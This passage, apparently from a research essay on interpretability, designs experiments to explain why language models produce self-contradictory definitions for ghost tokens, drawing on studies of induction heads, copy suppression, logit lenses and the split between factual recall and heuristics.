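The claim about overriding is harder to support. If a model repeats words because it has no better continuation, its predictions should be uncertain when the repetition starts. Mahaut and Franzon measured this for loops that arose by themselves after ordinary text, and for the same loops when the prompt already contained the repeated string twice. After ordinary text, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the beginning. When the prompt supplied the repeats, its predictions were uncertain at first and became confident around the second cycle. Repetition that arises by itself is therefore not always a sign of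 uncertainty.

An experimenter could check this for definitions by recording the probability of the second "person". A probability of 0.08, just ahead of several other nouns, would fit Schulz's idea of a fallback, while 0.9 would suggest that something is actively promoting the word.

Some of the attention heads that favoured the loop in Pythia 1.4b also differed between the two conditions. Head 4 of layer 4 and head 9 of layer 9 favoured it in both, while head 12 of layer 8 did so only after ordinary text and head 2 of layer 10 only when the prompt supplied the repeats. After ordinary text, most heads contributed a little to the loop and none worked strongly against it, whereas a few heads worked against it when the repeats were supplied. The researchers estimated which tokens each head favoured but did not switch any heads off, so they have not shown that these heads cause the loops.

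After ordinary text, the two shared heads became fully active only at the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model may need two copies of a string in its context before this kind of copying takes over. At "a person who is not a", no phrase has appeared twice yet, so the contradiction is more like the start of a natural loop than the continuation of an established one. Most of the loops they studied were also much longer, at around 25 tokens per cycle.

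### How a head copies "person"

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text that has mentioned "Michael Jordan". When "Michael" appears again, an induction head promotes "Jordan" rather than "Jackson" or "Faraday".

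An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. In "a person who is not a", the two would work together as follows:

1. At "person", the earlier head attends to the token just before it, "a". It adds this information to the residual stream at "person", which now records that "a" came before.
2. At the final "a", the induction head produces a query that matches positions with "a" before them. "Person" is such a position, so it gets a large attention weight.
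3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "person".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the two heads together are enough to produce this behaviour in a small two-layer model. Larger models have more layers and MLPs, and their copying is more complicated.

The noun cut blocks the second step because the final "a" can no longer attend to "person". But it also blocks heads that copy "person" for other reasons, such as a head that promotes every recent noun. To separate these cases, an experimenter could stop "person" from attending to the first "a", which removes the record an induction head needs, while still letting the final "a" attend to "person". If the repetition stops, an induction head was probably responsible. If it continues under this cut but stops under the noun cut, some other head is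 copying the noun.

In Watkins's prompt, the first "a" comes directly after a quotation mark and the second comes after a space, so GPT-J treats them as different tokens. The induction-head explanation therefore works only if the head responds to similar tokens as well as exact matches. Adding a word before the first "a", as in "usually a person who is not a", would give both the same token and show whether an exact match makes the repetition more likely.

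Some of Watkins's examples repeat several words, such as GPT-J's "a period of time that is not a period of time". The important prediction is the second "period", because once the model has written it, it can easily copy "of time" from the first occurrence of the phrase. A noun cut should still cover all three words, so that the model can't copy the phrase from "of" or "time".

Research on training fits Schulz's remark that transformers learn repetition very early. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a finding by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads appear abruptly early in training. It also cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads one by one, starting with the heads worst at copying. The model's copying ability fell almost steadily from the first removal, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute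 to it. Cutting only the few strongest induction heads may therefore leave much of the copying intact.

Neurons in the MLPs also contribute to repetition. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make models waste computation, Hiraoka and Inui found "repetition neurons" in the middle and top layers. Those in the middle layers tend to respond to repeating patterns, and those in the top layers push the model to repeat earlier text. A noun cut may keep information about which noun to repeat from reaching these neurons, but it doesn't switch them off.

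The same survey describes Wang and colleagues' theory of "induction head toxicity", in which induction heads drown out the other heads' contributions to the output. In Schulz's account, the other heads have nothing to contribute. If Wang and colleagues' theory applied to definitions, a model could repeat the category noun even for a real word whose meaning it has learned well. Under Schulz's account, this should be rare.

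### Copy suppression

Some heads work against copying, and the noun cut affects them too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these in GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10, known as L10H7. Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war". The mechanism has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model copy "love" and predict it as the next word.
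2. L10H7, at the last position, attends back to "love" because the model is currently predicting that word.
3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves "war" with a higher probability.

To find out how general this is, the researchers used L10H7's parameters to check which tokens' logits the head lowers most when it attends to a given token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the attended token itself was among the ten most suppressed. They then removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression. On ordinary web text, what remained explained 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

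When L10H7 attended to one form of a word, it often suppressed a related form most, such as the singular when it attended to the plural. It mostly doesn't suppress function words such as "of" and "the", which often need repeating. "Person" is a content word, so L10H7 should be able to suppress it.

This makes the noun cut harder to interpret. L10H7 has to attend to the first "person" to suppress the second, so cutting that edge in every head disables both copying and copy suppression. The cut could make "person" more probable, because it removes the suppression but may leave other causes of the repetition. For example, "person" may also reach the last position through "who" or "not", or the model may predict it anyway because it is a common word. A rise in its probability would therefore not prove that copying plays no part.

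GPT-2 small is a good model for testing this because it wrote "a person who is not a person" for one of Watkins's ghost tokens. An experimenter could block attention to the first "person" in every head, then in every head except L10H7 and L11H10, which both suppress copying. If direct copying causes the contradiction, the second "person" should lose the most probability when those two heads are left intact. Blocking attention only in those two heads should make it more probable.

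GPT-2 small has heads that suppress copying, but they don't always change the output, which may be why the model still writes the contradiction. In sentences where the correct answer was a name from earlier in the text, McDougall and colleagues found that the suppression was usually too weak to displace the name. In "All's fair in love and", "war" is a strong alternative that can take over when "love" loses probability. A ghost token may provide no such alternative, so "person" could stay ahead despite the suppression, though nobody has tested this for definitions.

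Models other than GPT-2 small also have copy-suppressing heads, including models as large as Pythia 6.9b. But the heads that McDougall and colleagues found in Llama 2 had much weaker effects, and several of Watkins's models are similar to Llama. An experiment on GPT-2 small might therefore not predict how those models behave.

### Copying against factual recall

The closest published experiment to the noun cut comes from Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They used prompts in which a model could either copy a word or recall a fact, such as:

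Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

The model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or answer "Apple" from what it learned in training. The researchers built 10,000 prompts of this kind from COUNTERFACT. GPT-2 small preferred the copied word in 96% of them.

"Google" is like the first "person" in a definition because the model may copy it. "Apple" is like a good condition because both depend on stored knowledge. Here, however, the model usually copies instead of using what it knows about the subject. The prompts encourage copying by repeating a whole sentence, but they show that a model can have the relevant information and still copy.

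In GPT-2 small, a few heads had most of the influence. L7H2, L7H10, L9H6 and L9H9 favoured the copied word, while the two copy-suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, opposed it. All six attended strongly to "Google". The copy-suppressing heads helped the factual answer mainly by lowering the logit of "Google", and did little to promote "Apple" directly.

Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the opposing heads L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small by multiplying their attention from the last position to "Google" by five. This raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9b, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Switching off L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small lowered the share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

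The researchers increased attention to the copied word, whereas a noun cut blocks it. They found that more attention to a word can reduce copying of it if the attention comes from certain heads. The effect of blocking that attention in every head is therefore hard to predict from this experiment.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study. They found a fault in the original data, where the prompts were supposed to contain only facts that the model could complete correctly. GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After they rebuilt the dataset, the main findings still held in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9b. Multiplying the attention by five raised the share of factual answers in GPT-2 small from 5% to 46%. (They call this change an "ablation", a term that usually means removing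 something.)

Their further tests showed that the result depends heavily on the model and the prompt:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B in place of the older models | Factual answers rose only from 15% to 22% |
| Second sentence rewritten as a question, attention unchanged | GPT-2 small answered factually in 49.8% of cases |
| The same questions, attention multiplied by five | 94% factual, but over 1,300 of 4,329 answers were neither of the two expected words |
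| "Redefine" replaced by other words, attention unchanged | Factual answers ranged from 1.9% ("Review") to 6.4% ("Assess") |
| Prompts sorted by topic, attention multiplied by five | The copied word still won in most topics |

The factual answer won in topics including cars and computers, which made up over half of the original prompts. Product names in these topics often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator", so the model didn't need to recall much.

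For Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues also set the factor to zero in the head that most favoured copying. This change, which is close to a noun cut in a single head, too had only a mild effect. Either Llama spreads its copying over more heads, or the method failed to find the right heads.

The result from the question format is the most useful one for the definition test. Avoiding a word-for-word repeat greatly reduced copying in GPT-2 small, about as much as changing its attention did. "A person who is not a" repeats only the word "a", so it should encourage copying far less than two nearly identical sentences. But a ghost token gives the model no fact to recall, so even weak copying might decide the outcome.

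### Other explanations of the contradiction

Apart from copying, another possible reason for "an X that is not an X" is that the model handles the word "not" badly. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues described above, Llama 3.1 got only about half of the negated prompts right. A model that largely ignores "not" won't detect the contradiction in "a person who is not a person". This may remove an obstacle to repeating the noun, but something else must make the model favor "person" in the first place, because "a person who is a person" would also be a strange thing to write.

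Another possibility is that the model memorised phrases such as "a word that is not a word", which might appear in texts about riddles, law or philosophy. Watkins's thirteen examples make this less likely as a full explanation, because they use six different nouns, including "a piece of music", and it is unlikely that all of these phrases are common. A model could also have learned the general pattern "an X that is not an X", but it would still have to copy the first noun to complete it.

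A simpler version of the frequency explanation is that "person" is common after "not a", so the model would write it whatever the category noun was. Supplying "a thing that is not a" would test this, because the model should still favour "person" if this explanation is right, but "thing" if it is copying the category noun.

Greedy sampling may also exaggerate the problem, since even a slight lead for "person" produces the contradiction every time. But sampling alone doesn't explain why "person" ranks first. Mahaut and Franzon tested loops with top-p sampling, which samples from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p$ below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, though the repeated words often changed, so loops don't depend entirely on greedy sampling. The contradiction might depend on it more, because it is a single choice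 made before any pattern of repetition exists.

The table shows how the noun cut should affect the second "person" under each explanation, assuming that no other tokens relay the noun and that copy suppression has little effect.

| Explanation | "Person" after the noun cut | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The model copies the first "person" | Much less probable | Use another noun, which the model should then repeat |
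| The model handles "not" badly | Less probable, if the first "person" promotes it | Remove "not", which should hardly change the prediction |
| The whole phrase is familiar | Less probable, because the phrase includes the first "person" | Count the phrase in the training text, and try an unusual noun |
| "Person" is common after "not a" | About as probable as before | Use another noun, after which the model should still write "person" |
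| Greedy sampling exaggerates a small lead | Possibly replaced by another noun after only a small change in probability | Compare the probabilities, and sample at temperature 1 |

The noun cut can't show whether a model repeats "person" by copying it or by recalling a familiar phrase, because both depend on information about the first "person". Schulz's version of the test would count it as support for copying if the contradiction disappeared, but an unusual category noun would make the evidence stronger. If a model continues "a xylophone that is not a" with "xylophone", and stops doing so under the noun cut, a memorised phrase is an unlikely cause.

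Counting phrases is practical for the Pythia models because their training text, the Pile, is public. For models whose training text isn't public, the unusual noun is the better check.

### Finding the layer where a noun takes the lead

Schulz also expected the repeated noun to take the lead at an earlier layer for a ghost token than for a normal word. The logit lens can measure this. It takes the residual stream $h^\ell$ after layer $\ell$, applies the model's final rescaling step and multiplies the result by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the last layer's output into logits:

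$$\text{LogitLens}(h^\ell) = W_U \, \text{Norm}(h^\ell)$$

The experimenter does this at every layer and ranks the tokens each time. There are then two reasonable ways to say when a token $y$ takes the lead:

$$\ell_{\text{first}}(y) = \min\{\ell : \text{rank}_\ell(y) = 1\}, \qquad \ell_{\text{settled}}(y) = \min\{\ell : \text{rank}_m(y) = 1 \text{ for all } m \ge \ell\}$$

Suppose that in GPT-J, "person" is the most probable token from layer 9 to layer 12, "member" is at layers 13 and 14, and "person" is again from layer 15 to the end. Schulz's prediction concerns a habit that no later layer overrides, so the layer where the final lead begins (15) fits it better than the layer where "person" first leads (9). The experimenter should also record the probability at each layer, because a token can lead with a probability of only 3%.

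The lens reading must also come from the final "a", where the model predicts the next word. At the first "person", the lens may show "person" strongly in the early layers simply because that is the input. Ortu and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small, where the lens's top token at the copied word's position was usually that word after the first attention step, long before the model predicted it anywhere else.

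### How early copied and recalled words appear

A small causal-tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL used about 40 prompts to find the layers where information about one chosen token moves to the last position, comparing memorised phrases with facts. For strings such as ".co.uk", this happened around layers 7 to 13 of 48. For set phrases in plain English, such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", it happened around layers 15 to 22, and for facts, such as the capital of Wales, around layers 25 to 35.

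This supports the idea that simple continuations need fewer layers than recalled knowledge. However, the memorised phrases were also easier for the model, which may explain some of the difference. The experiment also tested phrases memorised in training, not words copied from the prompt. If a definition contradicts itself because the phrase is familiar, the repeated noun could also appear early, so an early lead doesn't prove that the model copied it.

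Ortu and colleagues provide more direct evidence on copying, and it is less favourable to Schulz. In GPT-2 small, information about the copied word and the factual answer reached the last position at about the same depth, after six or seven of the twelve layers, so copying did not clearly come first. However, both processes were active in the same prompts, whereas Schulz wanted to compare a ghost token with a normal word.

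Words also differ in how early they usually appear. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracked the top-ranked token through the layers of four models, including GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9b, on text from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9b, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens in over 75% of cases, compared with about 33% in the final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early predictions.

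The researchers explain this as a sensible strategy when little information is available. The early layers come before most of the steps that collect information from other positions or retrieve stored knowledge, so frequent tokens are the safest prediction. The prediction becomes more specific as more information becomes available.

In Pythia 6.9b, which has 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. These averages give a baseline for Schulz's prediction. Since "person" is a noun, becoming the top prediction at layer 15 could already count as early in this model. The fairest comparison is with a noun of similar frequency that the model has not copied from the text.

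In the same results, Pythia 6.9b needed about 27 layers on average for the first token of a three-token answer, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. The later tokens are easier because the earlier ones narrow down the choice. When "period of time" is repeated, "of" and "time" will probably appear in early layers whatever caused the repetition, so the experimenter should measure the depth only at "period".

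If Schulz is right, "person" should settle well before the usual depth for nouns when the slot holds a ghost token. When the slot holds a normal word, "person" might still lead for a few layers before a better condition replaces it. This brief lead would support his idea that repetition is always present and that information about the word overrides it. To look for it, an experimenter can supply "a person who is not a" after a word such as "layman" and track both "person" and the eventual condition through the layers.

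### Limits of the logit lens

The model won't necessarily write the word at the top of the lens's list. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite the top token. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. A middle layer can hold the right condition in a form that the lens doesn't reveal, and "person" would then seem to have no competitor.

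The lens also behaves differently from model to model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more accurate by comparing the last layer's predictions with an earlier layer's. It assumes that the correct answer gains probability gradually in the later layers. DoLa helped Llama 1, the family its inventors had tested. On questions about common misconceptions, one measure of Llama 7B's accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.52. Pythia 6.9b also improved on this test, but most of the other models gained little or nothing, and Qwen 2 72B's score fell from 0.63 to 0.46.

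The researchers then used the lens to follow correct and incorrect answers through the layers. The probabilities of both were low at first, then rose sharply at the same layer. This is a problem for any test that compares depths. If a model promotes all its candidates at one layer, "person" and a good condition could each become the top candidate at the same depth even though they come from different mechanisms. Finding no difference between a ghost token and a normal word would then be little evidence for or against Schulz's explanation.

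The problem takes another form in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found almost no sign of either the copied or the factual answer in the model's first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer. They could not explain this. In such a model, the lens may show almost any answer taking the lead only in the late layers.

One remedy is the tuned lens, developed by Belrose and colleagues (2023). Middle layers may represent information differently from the last layer, so the tuned lens first applies a correction that it has learned for each layer:

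$$\text{TunedLens}(h^\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ come from training the lens to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. This training usually makes the readings more faithful, especially in early layers. Gupta and colleagues used this lens for all their layer measurements, with ready-made versions for GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9b.

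A lens trained to imitate the final output might favour frequent tokens when it has little information, even if the model itself doesn't. To check for this, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens on the most frequent token a thousand times less often. That token still dominated the early layers, so they concluded that the pattern comes from the model. The tuned lens is also trained on ordinary text, so its corrections could be wrong for ghost tokens, which may produce states unlike any in its training.

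Measuring the depth without a lens is therefore useful, and Gupta and colleagues did so by copying the state at the last position from one task into another. While Pythia 6.9b was answering questions with the options A to D, they inserted its state from a task where the answer was "positive" or "negative". When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. When they inserted it past a certain depth, the model answered "positive" or "negative", which showed that the inserted state had already fixed the type of answer. This depth closely matched the one they had found with the tuned lens.

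The same method would work for the category noun. An experimenter could run GPT-2 XL on "a thing that is not a" and "a person that is not a", with the same ghost token in both prompts, then copy the state at the final "a" from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. This would show at which layer the output changes from "person" to "thing". If the copied state comes from an early layer, the model can still attend to "person" afterwards and repeat it. If the output changes to "thing", the noun is already determined by that layer. GPT-2 XL suits this experiment because it wrote "a thing that is not a thing" in Watkins's survey and already has a tuned lens for comparison.

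## What each outcome shows about knowledge of the word

Cutting attention to the noun tests whether the model copies "person", while cutting attention to the defined word tests whether the model uses information about that word. To see both effects and how they interact, an experimenter can run each prompt four times: intact, with the word cut, with the noun cut, and with both cut.

### Four runs of one prompt

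All four runs use the same text, which includes the opening of the definition, such as "A typical definition of 'layman' would be 'a person who is not a". The word cut should be the widest one, and the noun cut should stay in place until the model has written the whole condition.

The run with both cuts is necessary because one source of information can mask another. In *Deneb-Vritra*, the researchers fine-tuned some versions of their model on options with shuffled names, so that these versions learned to rely on the descriptions. On questions with misplaced names, one of them followed the name only 11.2% of the time. Blocking attention to the names in four layers lowered this to 4.7%, so the names seemed to matter very little. But when the researchers blocked the descriptions instead, the versions trained this way followed the misplaced name on 56% to 58% of questions. They were still using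 information from the names, but the descriptions had outweighed it.

If Schulz is right that the model always tends to repeat the category noun but information about the word overrides this tendency, cutting attention to the noun alone may change very little for a word the model knows well. The tendency would show in the other runs if "person" became likely when attention to the word was cut and unlikely again when attention to both was cut.

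### Scoring the condition

Let $c$ be the whole condition, such as "member of the clergy". Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The score compares this probability with and without access to the defined word:

$$S(c) = \ln p(c \mid \text{intact}) - \ln p(c \mid \text{word cut})$$

Scores are in nats because the logarithms are natural. A score of 0 means access to the word does not change the probability of the condition, and 0.69 means access doubles it. A negative score means access lowers it.

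Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, used a similar comparison to measure factual knowledge. For a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and an answer $o$, they calculate:

$$\text{KaRR}_s = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}$$

The denominator is the answer's average probability over many possible subjects. For the fact that Shakespeare was a playwright, this average includes the probability of "playwright" after "Dante worked as a" and "Thomas Edison worked as a". The logarithm of the ratio resembles the definition score, except that it uses other subjects instead of cutting attention. Dong and colleagues combine it with a second ratio that leaves the relation unspecified instead of the subject. On 410 facts, the combined measure had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human assessments of the models' knowledge, compared with 0.08 to 0.32 for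 four other methods.

They also treat different names for the same answer, such as "playwright" and "dramatist", as one answer. The definition score should do the same by adding the probabilities of "cleric" and "member of the clergy" before taking the logarithm. Otherwise a cut that only changes the wording of the definition would look like a loss of information.

A single condition can still miss what the word contributes, so it makes sense to report the change across all possible next tokens $y$ as well:

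$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \left|\, p(y \mid \text{intact}) - p(y \mid \text{word cut}) \,\right|$$

$\Delta$ is the share of the probability, between 0 and 1, that cutting attention to the word moves from some tokens to others. If $\Delta$ is large but the score is near zero, the word affects the prediction in a way that the chosen condition doesn't capture.

### What counts as a reasonable condition

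The experimenter should fix the rules for a reasonable condition before seeing any output. Three rules cover most cases:

1. The condition is grammatical after "a person who is not a".
2. It does not contradict the category noun, so some people meet it and some do not. This excludes "human being" as well as "person".
3. It is true of the defined word.

Schulz's own standard consists of the first two rules, and only these apply to a ghost token.

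The third rule should be stricter, because a true condition can be a poor definition. A civilian is not a general, but neither is a sergeant, so "a person who is not a general" doesn't define "civilian". A stricter version would accept only conditions that a dictionary gives for the word, or equivalent wordings.

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) checked models' definitions of 429 rare English words by automatically matching each one against a list of accepted synonyms. To estimate the matcher's error, they had two language models judge every definition blind, and people checked a sample. The judges in the definition test should also not know which of the four runs produced an output.

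### An example with invented numbers

The table shows the score for three prompts, using invented probabilities. The three defined words are assumed to have the same number of tokens, so the model makes the same predictions for all three once the word cut hides them.

| Defined word | Condition | Intact | Word cut | Noun cut | Both cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| civilian | member of the armed forces | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 3.91 |
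| layman | member of the clergy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| ghost token | person | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The result for "civilian" is the easiest to interpret. Access to the word makes the right condition fifty times more likely, and the noun cut leaves it almost unchanged, as eggsyntax expected for a known word. Most of the score comes from the later tokens. If the word raises the probability of "member" from 0.24 to 0.60, that first token contributes 0.92 and the rest of the condition contributes 3.00, so measuring only the first token would miss more than three-quarters of the effect.

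With "layman", the model was using information about the word, since the word cut lowers the probability of "member of the clergy" from 0.60 to 0.20, a difference of 1.10 nats. The generated text doesn't show this effect because the default completion is also the right answer, and the model writes it in all four runs under greedy sampling.

The score for "layman" could not exceed 1.61 even if the model assigned the condition a probability of 1, because the default already gives it 0.20. The limit for "civilian" is 4.61, so the lower score for "layman" doesn't mean that the model has less knowledge of the word.

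For the ghost token, the text misleads in the opposite way, by overstating the effect of the word cut. Suppose "person" leads "member" by 0.25 to 0.22 in the intact run and trails it by 0.22 to 0.24 under the word cut. The greedy output changes from a contradiction to "member of the clergy", although the probabilities have hardly moved. The noun cut has a much larger effect, lowering "person" from 0.25 to 0.03.

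The same invented default can test Schulz's claim about overriding. Suppose that with "civilian" in the slot, the probability of "person" is 0.004 in the intact run and 0.0005 under the noun cut. Under the word cut, which blocks access to "civilian", it is 0.22, and under both cuts it is 0.03. The noun cut makes "person" eight times less likely when "civilian" is accessible and about seven times less likely when it is hidden. Copying would then be roughly as strong in both cases, and information about "civilian" would outweigh it when available. If the noun cut affected "person" only when "civilian" was hidden, it would seem more likely that the missing information had triggered the copying.

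Negative scores can also be informative. If "member of the clergy" has a probability of 0.03 after "civilian" but 0.20 when attention to the word is cut, its score is −1.90. The model must be using the word to rule out a definition it would otherwise favor by default.

### Interpreting the combinations

The table lists the main patterns an experimenter might see. A change in probability counts only if it exceeds the effect of an irrelevant cut. Floro and Benedetto made this comparison by cutting edges from an identity unrelated to the item.

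| Pattern | Reading it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Right condition survives the noun cut but not the word cut | The model uses information about the word | A clue in the spelling, or a loose association |
| Right condition in all four runs, less probable under the word cut | The word adds to a default that is already right | Disturbance from the cut |
| Right condition in all four runs, equally probable | The default is enough to produce the answer | The model may also know the word, but this item can't show it |
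| Right condition becomes less probable under the noun cut | "Person" relays information about the word | The whole phrase is familiar, or the cut does general damage |
| Contradiction appears under the word cut and disappears under both | Information about the word normally outweighs copying | The word cut increases attention to "person" |
| Contradiction survives the word cut but not the noun cut | The model copies the noun without help from the slot | The whole phrase is familiar |
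| Contradiction in all four runs | "Person" is the default, or reaches the last position indirectly | The noun cut removes copying and copy suppression together |
| Contradiction survives the noun cut but not the word cut | The content of the slot promotes "person" | It promotes "person" in any sentence |
| Wrong condition that disappears under the word cut | The model takes in the word but gets its meaning wrong | Confusion with a word of similar spelling |
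| Broken grammar after a cut | None | The cut has damaged the model's general ability to predict text |

### Whether the model "really believes" the definition

If the contradiction survives the noun cut, that alone doesn't show that the model would "really believe" it, contrary to what Schulz thought. Information about the noun may still reach the last position through "who" or "not", or the noun may be the default after "not a". Neither explanation involves the ghost token.

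Hiding "person" from the tokens in between as well would rule out the relay through them. Hiding the ghost token must then also change the result. If "person" stays just as likely, the definition can't have come from the ghost token. If its probability falls from 0.25 to 0.02, the vector in the ghost token's slot was promoting it.

Even that would be weak evidence of a belief. A random vector could happen to promote "person" in almost any sentence, even if the model doesn't treat the vector as a word for someone who isn't a person. To check this, an experimenter could remove "not" from the supplied opening, leaving "a person who is a". If the ghost token still promotes "person" just as much, the effect doesn't depend on the negation.

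This comparison requires a model that responds to "not". Zhou and colleagues checked whether the sensitivity to negation they measured could be an accident of the answers they had chosen. The probability of such a result by chance was below 0.002 for every model. Their models therefore respond to negation, but often wrongly, so a model may not internally represent a contradiction in the text.

If a model really holds a meaning for a word, that meaning should also affect how it uses the word elsewhere. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tests this with translation. The prompt gives a familiar noun a new meaning from an unrelated category, and the model then translates a sentence containing the noun. Across all models and conditions, about 75% of the translations used the new meaning and 19% the familiar one. The new meaning was used in 64% of cases even when the sentence favoured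 the familiar one, and in 86% when the sentence supported the new one.

Researchers could run the same task on a ghost token without supplying a definition. If the model defines the token as a person who is not a person but translates it as "table" in one sentence and "yesterday" in another, the token has no stable meaning for the model. For real words, the task might show how strongly the model associates a word with its meaning. The odds of following the supplied definition were about twice as high for rare words as for common ones, which suggests that the familiar meanings of rare words are easier to override.

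### Reasonable answers without knowledge

In the invented example, the noun cut gives the ghost token a reasonable condition, as Schulz predicted, and its definition becomes "a person who is not a member of the clergy". This supports his explanation of the repetition, but the model still has no information about the ghost token. With a real word in the slot, a reasonable condition under the noun cut doesn't show knowledge of the word either if the default is just as good.

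Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, showed how much a model can achieve with good defaults. They gave BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "Steve Jobs was born in ____". They also hid the subject, so that the model had to predict a birthplace without knowing whose it was. In more than half of the relations they tested, the correlation between its predictions with and without the subject was above 0.6.

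Part of BERT's apparent knowledge came from the choice of questions. In LAMA, a standard set of factual questions, the five most common answers to each type of question covered 48% of the cases on average. Cao and colleagues built a comparable set with evenly distributed answers, where the top five covered less than 8%. On this set, BERT's five most common predictions still covered 52% of the cases, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

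A prompt can score higher even when it matches the question less well. When the task was to name the places where people worked, "x was born in y" found the right answer 40% of the time, compared with 11% for "x used to work in y". The prompt about birth scored higher because it led the model towards places that were common among the answers.

A definition test could go wrong in the same way if half of the test words were like "layman", because a model could then score well on accuracy by always writing about the clergy. The conditions should therefore vary widely across the test words, and the experimenter should compare accuracy in the intact run with accuracy under the word cut.

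### Recall, heuristics and guesses

A high score shows that the model used something about the word, but this might only be its spelling. A model could define "nonsmoker" as "a person who is not a smoker" without having learned the word, because the word contains "smoker". Suppressing attention to the word would remove that clue and produce a high score.

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in factual recall. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned the fact or may be responding to a name that sounds Swedish. The paper's method, PRISM, builds a separate set of prompts for each of four scenarios. The sets differ between models because models have learned different things. The table describes the sets for GPT-2 XL.

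| Scenario | How the researchers chose the prompts | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Openings of Wikipedia sentences that continue with an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Little-known subjects, with an answer of the right type that appears for only one wording of the question | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (the right answer is Berlin) | 3,282 |
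| Heuristics | Invented names, with an answer that appears for at least five wordings and matches a surface clue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | Well-known subjects, with a correct answer that appears for at least five wordings and matches no detected clue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 |

An answer counted as appearing if it was among the model's top three predictions. The researchers treated a subject as well known if its Wikipedia page-view figure for 2019 was above 1,000. The questions covered seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and field of work.

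Saynova and colleagues looked for three kinds of surface clue. The first is overlap between the name and the answer, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The second is the apparent origin of a name. To detect it, they asked the model which country or city the name was common in and checked whether the original answer was among its top ten predictions. The third is prompt bias, where the wording alone suggests the answer. To detect this, they replaced the name with "He", "She" or "It" and checked the top ten again. GPT-2 XL's answer that Balo Windhair is a citizen of Canada failed this check.

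They then ran causal tracing on each set and repeated the blocking experiment from *Dissecting Recall*, with windows of nine layers. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Scenario | States that mattered most in causal tracing | Largest drop from blocking the subject | Largest drop from blocking the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Late layers at the last position | 7% | 50% |
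| Guesswork | Late layers at the last position | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | None stood out | Almost none | 20% |
| Exact recall | Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token | 80% | Smaller than in *Dissecting Recall* |

Only exact recall clearly showed the pattern that earlier work had attributed to factual recall in general. When the researchers mixed prompts answered by exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the averaged causal tracing results still showed this pattern, although two-thirds of the prompts did not show it on their own. An average score over many definitions could hide a similar mixture, so results for individual words are more useful.

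The heuristics results were also an average. When the wording suggested the answer, blocking an invented name clearly raised the answer's probability. When the name itself suggested the answer, blocking it lowered the probability only slightly, which is surprising because the answer seems to depend on the name. Saynova and colleagues say that the small effects need further analysis. They blocked attention only from the last position, so information about the name may still have reached that position through other tokens. An experimenter who blocks attention to a word this narrowly could likewise miss the effect of a clue inside it, such as the "smoker" in "nonsmoker".

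PRISM also casts doubt on the older figures that the definition test relies on. Of the 1,209 COUNTERFACT prompts that *Dissecting Recall* used with GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues found that 510 might involve heuristics and only about 478 probably involved exact recall. Around 365 concerned subjects that the model was unlikely to have memorised. The drop of up to 60% from blocking attention to the subject is therefore an average over several processes, and the effect for well-known words could be larger.

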